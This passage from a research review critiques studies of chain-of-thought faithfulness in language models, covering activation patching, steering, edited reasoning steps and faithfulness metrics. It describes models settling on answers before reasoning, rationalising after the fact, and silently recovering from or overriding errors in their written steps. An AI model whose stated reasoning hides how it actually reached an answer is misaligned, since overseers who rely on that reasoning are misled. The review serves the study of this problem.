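| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.0820 | 12.66 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0555 | 8.21 |
| phi-4 | 0.0065 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0014 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0000 | 0.00 |

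The index was also exactly zero for 17 of the 20 answers tested on TruthfulQA and for 5 of the 20 GSM8K problems. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues call such cases "bypass", meaning that the model reaches its answer without depending on the reasoning text. They add that a low value in one layer does not necessarily indicate bypass, because a lower layer may already have moved information from the reasoning text elsewhere.

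There are other reasons for doubt. The index is zero whenever random patches do as much damage as patches to the reasoning. Random positions can include words of the question, so a model that depends heavily on both the question and the reasoning can still score zero. The prompt without reasoning is also shorter, so the same position in the two prompts may hold different kinds of text.

The models also didn't write any of the reasoning themselves. On StrategyQA, it consisted of facts, subquestions and evidence from the dataset. On TruthfulQA, the prompts contained only the sentence "Let's think step by step", followed by the answer. The zeros on TruthfulQA show that this sentence had little effect, but they don't show whether a model would use actual reasoning.

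Qwen3-4B is the clearest example of how much the design matters. Its index on StrategyQA was zero in every layer, but it followed more than three quarters of the patched steps in the invented-word problems. The results do not contradict each other, because the tasks and texts both differed, but the zero cannot mean that this model generally ignores its reasoning.

### Reading an answer before the reasoning

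Patching can also help test whether a model has settled on an answer before it writes any reasoning. The main evidence comes from *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), previously titled *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. To build the paper's classifier, the researchers took the model's average activations at the end of the prompt for questions it went on to answer yes, and subtracted the average for questions it went on to answer no. The difference is a direction in activation space, and the classifier scores a new question by how closely its activations align with that direction.

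The table breaks the AUC (0.5 is guessing) down by task, with 500 new questions for each.

| Task | Lowest AUC | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988 | 1.000 |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.993 | 0.999 |
| Plausibility of sports sentences | 0.808 | 0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 | 0.878 |

Even if a classifier accurately predicts the answer from the model's activations, the model may not use the same information to produce its answer. For a question about whether a footballer shot a free throw, the activations at the end of the prompt may represent that the two sports don't match. A classifier can predict the answer from that mismatch, even if the model does not compute the answer until it has written out both sports.

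A state can also contain relevant information that the model fails to use. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested Gemma 2 9B on sequences of brackets. Classifiers identified how many brackets were still open from the model's states with 82.0% accuracy, but the model solved none of the problems when it wrote out its reasoning. The zero score may partly reflect a problem with the answer format, but the contrast is still a reason not to assume that a model uses information just because a classifier can decode it.

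Cox and colleagues therefore steered the models, adding a multiple of the direction to the state in one layer to push correct answers towards the wrong option. More than half of the answers flipped. That figure means little by itself, because a model reduced by the push to guessing between two options would also flip about half of its answers.

For comparison, they pushed the activations equally hard in random directions at right angles to the answer direction. Random pushes flipped up to about 50% of answers, but pushing along the answer direction was more effective for every model and task. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which random pushes disturbed less. This is good evidence that the answer direction has a specific causal influence on the answer.

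This result is weaker evidence that the answer was settled before the reasoning, because the intervention continued until the model had written its answer. Changing the activations only at the last token of the prompt would test this more directly.

A language model also classified the steered responses by whether the stated premises were true and whether the answer followed from them. In a random sample of 200, 108 responses had false premises that did not support the answer, 47 had false premises that supported it, and 40 had true premises that did not support it. The steering thus often damaged the reasoning instead of producing a coherent argument for the new answer. When the classifying model judged the sample again, it gave the same label in 81.5% of cases.

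The results were different for GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model. The AUC on anachronisms was still above 0.9, but steering flipped hardly any more answers than random pushes did. Cox and colleagues speculate that reasoning models depend more on their written reasoning. Their steering method may also work badly on such a model. In either case, an answer can be easy to decode from a direction even when steering along that direction has little measurable effect on the answer.

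### What the states contain with and without reasoning

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* compares a model's state at the answer position when it answers directly with its state there after a chain of thought. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks an activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature represents one concept. They removed the features that were active in both runs from the state in the direct run and measured how far the probability of the answer fell:

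Δp = P(answer, original state) − P(answer, state without the shared features).

Removing the shared features lowered the probability substantially in five models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. Removing an equal number of features active in only one run had almost no effect, even when the researchers made the change to the state equally large. Removing the shared features from the run with reasoning also had a large effect.

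The similarity between the two runs poorly predicted these effects. Cases with above-median similarity had an above-median fall in probability 54% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The effect usually peaked in the middle-to-late layers, such as layer 24 of 28 in Qwen3-1.7B on LogiQA. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, Δp differed by up to 0.3 between adjacent layers, so a result from a single layer is hard to generalise.

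The paper interprets a large Δp as a sign of faithful reasoning. But the shared features were active even when the model had written no reasoning, so the result is equally consistent with a model that chooses its answer first and explains it afterwards. The researchers also included only questions that the model answered the same way with and without reasoning, where the written reasoning is least likely to have changed the answer. The experiment does show that, on these questions, the model depends on much of the same internal content whether or not it writes out its reasoning.

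Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, studied problems where reasoning makes a large difference. Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of GSM8K problems with reasoning and 8.7% without. They took the model's hidden state at a single reasoning token and patched it into the end of a prompt that asked for the answer alone. They repeated this for every reasoning token and about half of the layers. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one patch led to the correct answer, often even when the original reasoning had ended in a wrong answer.

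That percentage is much less impressive than it sounds because each problem had nearly 3,000 chances to succeed. A control experiment took about 65,000 successful patches from 100 problems and replaced the states with random ones of the same magnitude. The answer was still correct 20.7% of the time, an average of about 135 successes per problem. Random patches might therefore also reach the right answer at least once on most problems. The fall to 20.7% is better evidence that the content of the states matters, but it overstates the effect because the control included only patches that had already succeeded.

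On one problem, a patch made the model write out a new calculation, although the prompt told it not to show steps. The problem asks how many days a 20-foot bamboo plant that grows 30 inches a day will take to reach 600 inches. The original reasoning divided 600 by 30 and gave 20 days. After a patch from the word "find", the model wrote that 20 feet is 240 inches, subtracted this from 600, divided the remaining 360 by 30 and correctly answered 12.

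This was typical of the successes. Llama answered correctly in 62.5% of cases when a patch led it to write full reasoning, but in only 10.8% when it gave just an answer, which was barely more often than without a patch. Patches from the first quarter of the reasoning also succeeded more often than those from the last quarter (33.6% against 22.0%), even though the later states came after more of the calculation. The states seem to help mainly by restarting written reasoning, and seldom by supplying a finished answer.

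Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, extended the method to 25 tasks. For each question, they averaged the states that had produced the correct answer when patched in and subtracted half the average of those that had failed. They then rotated the last state of the direct prompt to point in the resulting direction. Average accuracy rose from 46% to 85% for Llama and from 52% to 86% for Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 69% and 77% with ordinary reasoning. With the rotated state, both models wrote only about 19 tokens per question.

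The researchers needed the correct answers to choose which states to average, so these accuracies do not show that the models already encoded the answers before the rotation. On a yes-or-no question, the direction may represent little more than the correct option. A direction averaged over all the questions in a task gave no improvement, and predicting each question's direction from the prompt also failed. On GSM8K, where the answer has to be calculated, the models still wrote an average of 39 and 52 tokens after the rotation, so they usually worked out the answer in writing even when the direction was chosen using the correct answers.

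## Whether the intervention changes what it measures

Researchers alter a model's text or internal state usually to learn how it behaves when nothing has been altered. Its behavior in the two cases can differ if the alteration itself changes how the model computes its answer. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a change in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B while it added pairs of three-digit numbers. The paper used this task because the model might manage it without written steps, so it was an open question whether it used the steps it wrote.

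The model's natural reasoning texts varied slightly in form, so the researchers put 256 of them into one fixed format that differed only in the numbers. For 212 + 345, the text would split 345 into 300, 40 and 5 and continue:

212 + 300 = 512, 512 + 40 = 552, 552 + 5 = 557.

It then gives the sum, 557, and repeats it in a reminder to output only that number.

### Changing one number or both copies of it

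In the first experiment, the researchers changed a digit in one number and recorded the next number the model wrote. For example, if the second 512 becomes 612, the next sum should be 652. Over the five steps they tested, the model wrote the number implied by the edit 39.3% of the time on average. When they changed the result of the last addition, just before the model had to repeat it as the sum, the model copied the changed number only about half the time.

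Kang and colleagues conclude that in the other half, the model had already determined its answer without relying on the reasoning text. This does not follow, because "552 + 5" is still in the text just before the altered result, and the model could have added the two numbers again.

A further test explains much of the low average. Each intermediate sum appears twice in the text, once as a result and once at the start of the next addition. The table shows how often the model wrote the implied number after the second addition, and uses the example to describe the changes.

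| Changed numbers | Implied number (%) |
|---|---|
| First 512 | 9.4 |
| Second 512 | 21.1 |
| Both | 100.0 |
| Second 512 and both mentions of the addition before it | 58.8 |
| First 512 and both mentions of the addition before it | 19.5 |

The model always followed the two copies when they agreed, even though 212 + 300 = 612 is false, but it usually did not follow the altered copy when they disagreed. Kang and colleagues infer that when the copies disagree, the model works out from the question what the number should be. The same pattern appeared at the end of the text, where changing only the last statement of the sum never changed the model's output, but changing the last two statements changed it 99.2% of the time.

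The 21.1% therefore measures how often the model follows one copy of a number when the other copy conflicts with it. It is weak evidence of how much the model uses the number when both copies agree, as they do in unaltered text. The choice is also not all-or-nothing, because the model often gave substantial probability to both the original number and the implied one in the same run.

### Four kinds of continuation

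In the second experiment, the model could keep writing after the edit. Editing each of the 256 texts at 12 places gave 3,072 continuations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled all of them, and two people labelled 60.

| Label | What the model does | People (%) | Claude (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Acknowledges the error and fixes it | 73.3 | 66.6 |
| Follow-through | Carries the error into a wrong final answer | 3.3 | 11.7 |
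| Recovery | Adds a step that cancels the error without admitting it | 10.0 | 15.7 |
| Override | Calculates with the error, then states the right answer anyway | 13.3 | 6.0 |

In one recovery, the problem was 252 + 175, and the edit made the model's text start with 252 + 500. The model subtracted 325 and got the correct answer, 427. In one override, the model followed the error to 601 but then gave the correct sum, 901.

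Kang and colleagues count corrections and follow-through as signs of real reasoning, and recoveries and overrides as signs that the model is justifying an answer it already has. They concede that a correction is ambiguous, because the model may already have computed its answer. About 70% of the continuations are corrections, so the experiment doesn't settle the main question.

Even when the model recovers, the altered step can affect what it writes next. To subtract exactly 325, for example, the model must have used the 500. The percentages are also rough. The 60 hand-labelled continuations come from only five addition problems, and the researchers adjusted Claude's instructions until it agreed with 57 of those labels, so its agreement on the continuations not labelled by hand is probably lower.

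The more important limitation applies to every experiment that adds mistakes to the reasoning. Even if the text generated after an edit justifies a known answer, this does not show that the original text was a justification. Kang and colleagues therefore reject the practice, introduced by Lanham and colleagues, of treating an unchanged final answer as a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

### Patching at different layers

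The frequent corrections suggested that the model detects an altered number and then relies on it less. The third and fourth experiments tested this on the second addition, where changing one copy had produced the implied number 21.1% of the time.

In the third, the researchers left the text unchanged but replaced the model's internal state at the altered number with the state from a run on a different question, where that number was correct. Patches in layers 5 to 19 mostly produced the implied number, while earlier and later patches mostly left the original number. Late patches probably fail because the model has already used the number, as in the patching experiments on other tasks. Kang and colleagues explain the early failures by proposing that the model checks the number in its first few layers and marks it as unreliable. A patch in a middle layer would then replace the marked state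 with an unmarked one.

They also patched every layer from the first up to a chosen one and got almost the same pattern. This is evidence against the idea that the model detects the error at later words by using the altered number's early states, because those states contained the altered number in this version too. The result is consistent with a mark in the state itself.

A simpler possibility is that, by the middle layers, the patched state has gathered information from the rest of the run it came from, such as the other copy of the number or even the total. The patch would then add more support for the altered number than a changed digit does, which would raise the success rate without any detection.

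### Frozen attention

An attention head determines how much each position in the text draws on each earlier position. Its output at position i is

Σ w(i, j) × v(j), summed over the positions j up to i,

where v(j) is the content available at position j and w(i, j) is the weight the head gives it. Normally both depend on the text. In the fourth experiment, Kang and colleagues took v from the edited text but replaced w with weights recorded in other runs.

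They recorded the weights on 20 further addition problems, once without an edit and once with the same step edited, and applied each set to all 256 edited texts. With weights from unedited runs, the model wrote the implied number 73.3% of the time. With weights from edited runs, it wrote that number 14.7% of the time, close to the 21.1% when it set its own weights.

The researchers infer that the model detects the edit and shifts its attention away from the altered number, and that forcing it to attend as usual restores the number's influence. Attention weights from edited runs serve as a control. Freezing attention to those weights did not raise the rate at which the model followed the altered number, which suggests that freezing attention is not enough by itself to produce the effect.

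Even with this control, the *unedited* weights could create a pathway the model does not normally use. In an unedited run, a head may attend to the second 512 partly because it matches the first. Forcing the head to attend to 612 in the same way combines weights and content that would not naturally occur together. Kang and colleagues cite Makelov and colleagues (2024), who showed that changing an internal representation can activate a dormant pathway, making something look causally important when it ordinarily is not.

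Results for the other steps add to this concern. Weights from unedited runs generally raised the rate, but at the first addition, weights from edited runs often led the model to write wrong numbers that resembled the original or implied number. When the model had to repeat the final sum, it followed the edit less often with either set of frozen weights than with its attention unfrozen. The researchers suspect that freezing attention damages the computation because the weights no longer fit the content. Applying the same weights to unedited texts would show how large the damage is.

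The double edit is better evidence about ordinary use because it doesn't restrict the model's attention. The model followed the copies every time both were changed, so they evidently have a strong influence when they agree. This supports the researchers' main claim that changing a single copy understates a step's influence. But it doesn't support the idea that the model has a general error detector, since the model continued from a false sum. The disagreement between the copies seems to matter more than the error.

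Kang and colleagues also looked for a trace of the edit in the model's internal state. They took a direction that an earlier study had linked to backtracking, which they call "doubt", and subtracted it from the state at the altered number. The model then wrote the implied number 56.6% of the time, while subtracting random directions had no meaningful effect. But the average difference between edited and unedited states was small and almost unrelated to the doubt direction. Doubt can evidently change how much the model relies on a number, but there is little sign that an edit normally produces it. The researchers call this result inconclusive.

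### Compensation inside the network

Kang and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found similar compensation on a smaller scale. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), backup attention heads took over when researchers disabled the usual ones. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), other components preserved the behaviour when researchers removed one. This compensation can make a component that the model normally uses look unnecessary.

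Kang and colleagues argue that their finding goes further because a small error is enough to cause the shift, without anyone disabling a component. Their evidence is narrow, though. They repeated the first experiment with two other prompts for GPT-OSS-20B and with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. In these settings, the model almost always followed the edit at some steps and almost never at others, and the Llama model followed it much more often overall.

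The same caution applies when an internal intervention has no effect. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tried to alter how models carry digits when adding, first by using a learned set of directions and then by transferring short stretches of internal states. Neither attempt supported a simple causal account of carrying, but the paper notes that this does not show the information was missing.

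It also tested reasoning texts with natural errors instead of artificial edits. Two versions of a model, from an earlier and a later stage of training, each solved 100 additions and then received the other's texts. Ten of the earlier version's texts ended in a wrong answer. The later version repeated the error in seven of them and gave the right answer in three. Ten cases is a small sample, and the later version may have just copied the stated answer in those seven, but the wrong texts clearly influenced a model that could usually add.

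### Why the lookup study found the opposite

In the addition task, patching a middle layer had a much larger effect than changing one number in the text. In the lookup study, *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, editing the text had the larger effect. If models generally stopped relying on text that had been altered, patching should have had the larger effect there too.

The most important difference is probably how easily the model can find a contradiction. In the addition text, the unaltered copy is next to the altered one. In the lookup task, the conflicting fact is one of many in the prompt, and the altered word has its own entry, so the model can look that up next without returning to the fact that the edit contradicts.

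The tasks also differ in what the model can do without the step. GPT-OSS-20B may be able to add two three-digit numbers directly, and the question determines every intermediate sum. Qwen3-4B could also recompute an altered step in the lookup task, but only by searching a list of invented words and sometimes following several links. The models and their training differ too, so the comparison cannot isolate a single cause.

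The double edit suggests that the contradiction between the two copies of the number matters most. Once both copies agreed, text editing in the addition task worked every time, at least as often as in the lookup study. Writing the word twice in a lookup chain and altering only one copy would test this explanation. If it is right, the success rate for text editing should fall sharply.

### Small models trained on synthetic chains

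With a model trained from scratch, researchers control everything it has learned from. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (February 2026), Wang, Alazali and Zhong trained three-layer models on two million short chains such as

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96.

The first part is the question, the second is the reasoning and the third is the answer. All numbers are remainders after division by 97, so −1 becomes 96.

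The researchers then made some chains unreliable. With one probability they replaced a number in the question, and with another they replaced the product in the reasoning step. The answer always came from the original question, so each replacement made one part of the chain a worse guide to the answer. A model could learn two pure strategies:

- **Stepwise reasoning:** the answer follows from the reasoning step, whatever the question says.
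- **Skip-step reasoning:** the answer follows from the question, whatever the reasoning step says.

When no steps are replaced, answering from the step and answering from the question both fit the training data perfectly, yet the models learned to use the step. The researchers attribute this to a preference for simpler rules, since the step leaves one operation to do and the question leaves two. Changing the step nearly always changed the answer until errors in the reasoning steps passed a certain level, after which the answer depended less and less on the step. When the question was harder, it took more errors before the models began to skip the steps.

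A model trained with errors in 1% of the questions and 10% of the steps first reasoned stepwise, then entered a mixed mode and finally skipped the step. In the mixed mode, it answered correctly when question and step agreed, but when they conflicted, it spread its probabilities almost evenly over all 97 numbers. Around this time, its internal states differed most between consistent and inconsistent chains, which the researchers interpret as an early form of self-checking.

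Replacing the step with a random one would change nearly every answer of both a stepwise model and a mixed one, so a flip rate could not distinguish them. The mixed model gives confused answers because the experimenter made the step conflict with the question, and it never does so when the two agree.

These models are a less independent check on interventions than they seem. Although the researchers know the training data, they identify a model's strategy mainly from how it responds when the question and the steps conflict, which is itself an intervention test. They also studied only training to predict the next token, not the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models.

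Their last experiment shows that even a controlled task can give a misleading score. The step is d × c, with numbers taken as remainders after division by 38. The paper treats c = 0, 2 or 19 as a shortcut to the answer and measures how often the answer stays the same when d changes. But if c = 0, the answer is 0 for every d, so even a model that follows every step will give the same answer. If the three shortcut values are equally common, such a model would keep its answer about 52% of the time, compared with about 8% over all values of c. The paper also reports that this rate was lower on the shortcut questions and takes that as evidence of more skipping, although by its own definition a lower rate means less skipping.

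### Can the metrics recognise a faithful explanation?

A more direct check is to test whether a metric scores an explanation known to be faithful higher than one known to be unfaithful. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) defines a metric's *diagnosticity* as the probability that it does so. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) extends the idea to explanations in words.

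The researchers start with a question such as "Is Rihanna a singer?" and make two versions of a model. One learns that Rihanna is a researcher and the other that she is a lawyer. Both should answer no, but for different reasons. They then give the first version two prepared explanations, one that calls her a researcher and one a lawyer. Only the first explanation is faithful to that version.

A metric gets 1 point if it scores the faithful explanation higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise. Diagnosticity is the average number of points over all pairs, so random scores would give 0.5. In the main tests, the model gets the new fact from the prompt.

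Four of the metrics use alterations from Lanham and colleagues: cutting the explanation, replacing it with dots, adding a mistake and rewording it. For the first three, the score is the fall in the probability of the model's original answer. For rewording, it is 1 minus that fall. A fifth metric, CC-SHAP, compares each input word's contribution to the answer with its contribution to the explanation. The table gives the results for Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, in that order.

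| Metric | Fact-checking | Object counting | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.756 / 0.838 | 0.566 / 0.724 | 0.468 / 0.435 |
| Filler tokens | 0.828 / 0.893 | 0.630 / 0.843 | 0.682 / 0.585 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.534 / 0.427 | 0.614 / 0.579 | 0.542 / 0.402 |
| Rewording | 0.556 / 0.525 | 0.425 / 0.385 | 0.448 / 0.525 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.442 / 0.488 |

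A fourth task used analogies between capital cities, but the edits there often failed. Zaman and Srivastava checked the edits by testing whether the model assigned a higher probability to the faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. It did nearly always in fact-checking but less than half the time for the analogies, and they call the scores on that task unreliable.

The filler-tokens metric performed best overall and was the only one significantly above 0.5 on every task with both models. The adding-mistakes metric, which many later studies adapted, often scored close to chance. But in this study a small model created the mistakes by swapping a single word for its opposite, so the result may not apply to a careful change to a calculation.

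The success of filler tokens depends heavily on the setup. The table shows its scores for Qwen under three conditions.

| Where the new fact is | Who wrote the explanations | Fact-checking | Object counting | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | Researchers | 0.828 | 0.630 | 0.682 |
| In the model's weights | Researchers | 0.498 | 0.496 | – |
| In the prompt | The model | 0.485 | 0.528 | 0.507 |

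The second fact-checking score means little, because editing the weights often failed on that task. But on object counting, the edits worked better than the prompt, and the score still fell to chance. The prompt probably gave higher scores because it contains the new fact, so the metric can succeed by detecting whether the explanation agrees with a sentence the model has just read.

The last row is also hard to interpret, because the model's own explanations often failed to mention the edited fact. Zaman and Srivastava find no significant overall difference between prepared and model-written explanations. Still, the first row does not show that the filler-token test would correctly identify a faithful chain of thought written by the model itself.

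The scores also depend on whether a metric uses probabilities or only counts changed answers. On fact-checking with Qwen, counting only changed answers lowered the score for filler tokens from 0.828 to 0.500 and the score for early answering from 0.756 to 0.496, presumably because most answers stayed the same for both explanations, which gives a tie.

Some alterations change more than intended. Early answering kept only the first third of an explanation's characters, so one about the baseball player Satchel Paige ended mid-word at "profess". The probability of the original answer fell from 0.96 to 0.05, even though the prompt still contained the fact that settled the answer. In another example, the rewording model added "The best answer is: No" to the explanation. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, propose patching activations to avoid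 such unnatural inputs. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that patching would not remove the problem entirely, since the effect of a patch depended strongly on the layer.

The choice of formula mattered even more than the choice of alteration. The February 2025 version of *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* counted ties as failures and used the absolute change in probability. It concluded that all the metrics often failed to beat chance. For Gemma on fact-checking, filler tokens scored 0.280 in that version and 0.893 in the published one.

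Ties are unlikely to explain a jump of that size in a score based on probabilities, so most of it probably comes from the sign. A score of 0.280 means that replacing the *unfaithful* explanation with dots usually changed the probability more than replacing the faithful one did. The likely reason is that the unfaithful explanation contradicted the prompt and lowered the probability of the model's answer, so removing it raised that probability again. If so, the unfaithful text had the larger causal effect, and only the direction of that effect identified it as unfaithful.
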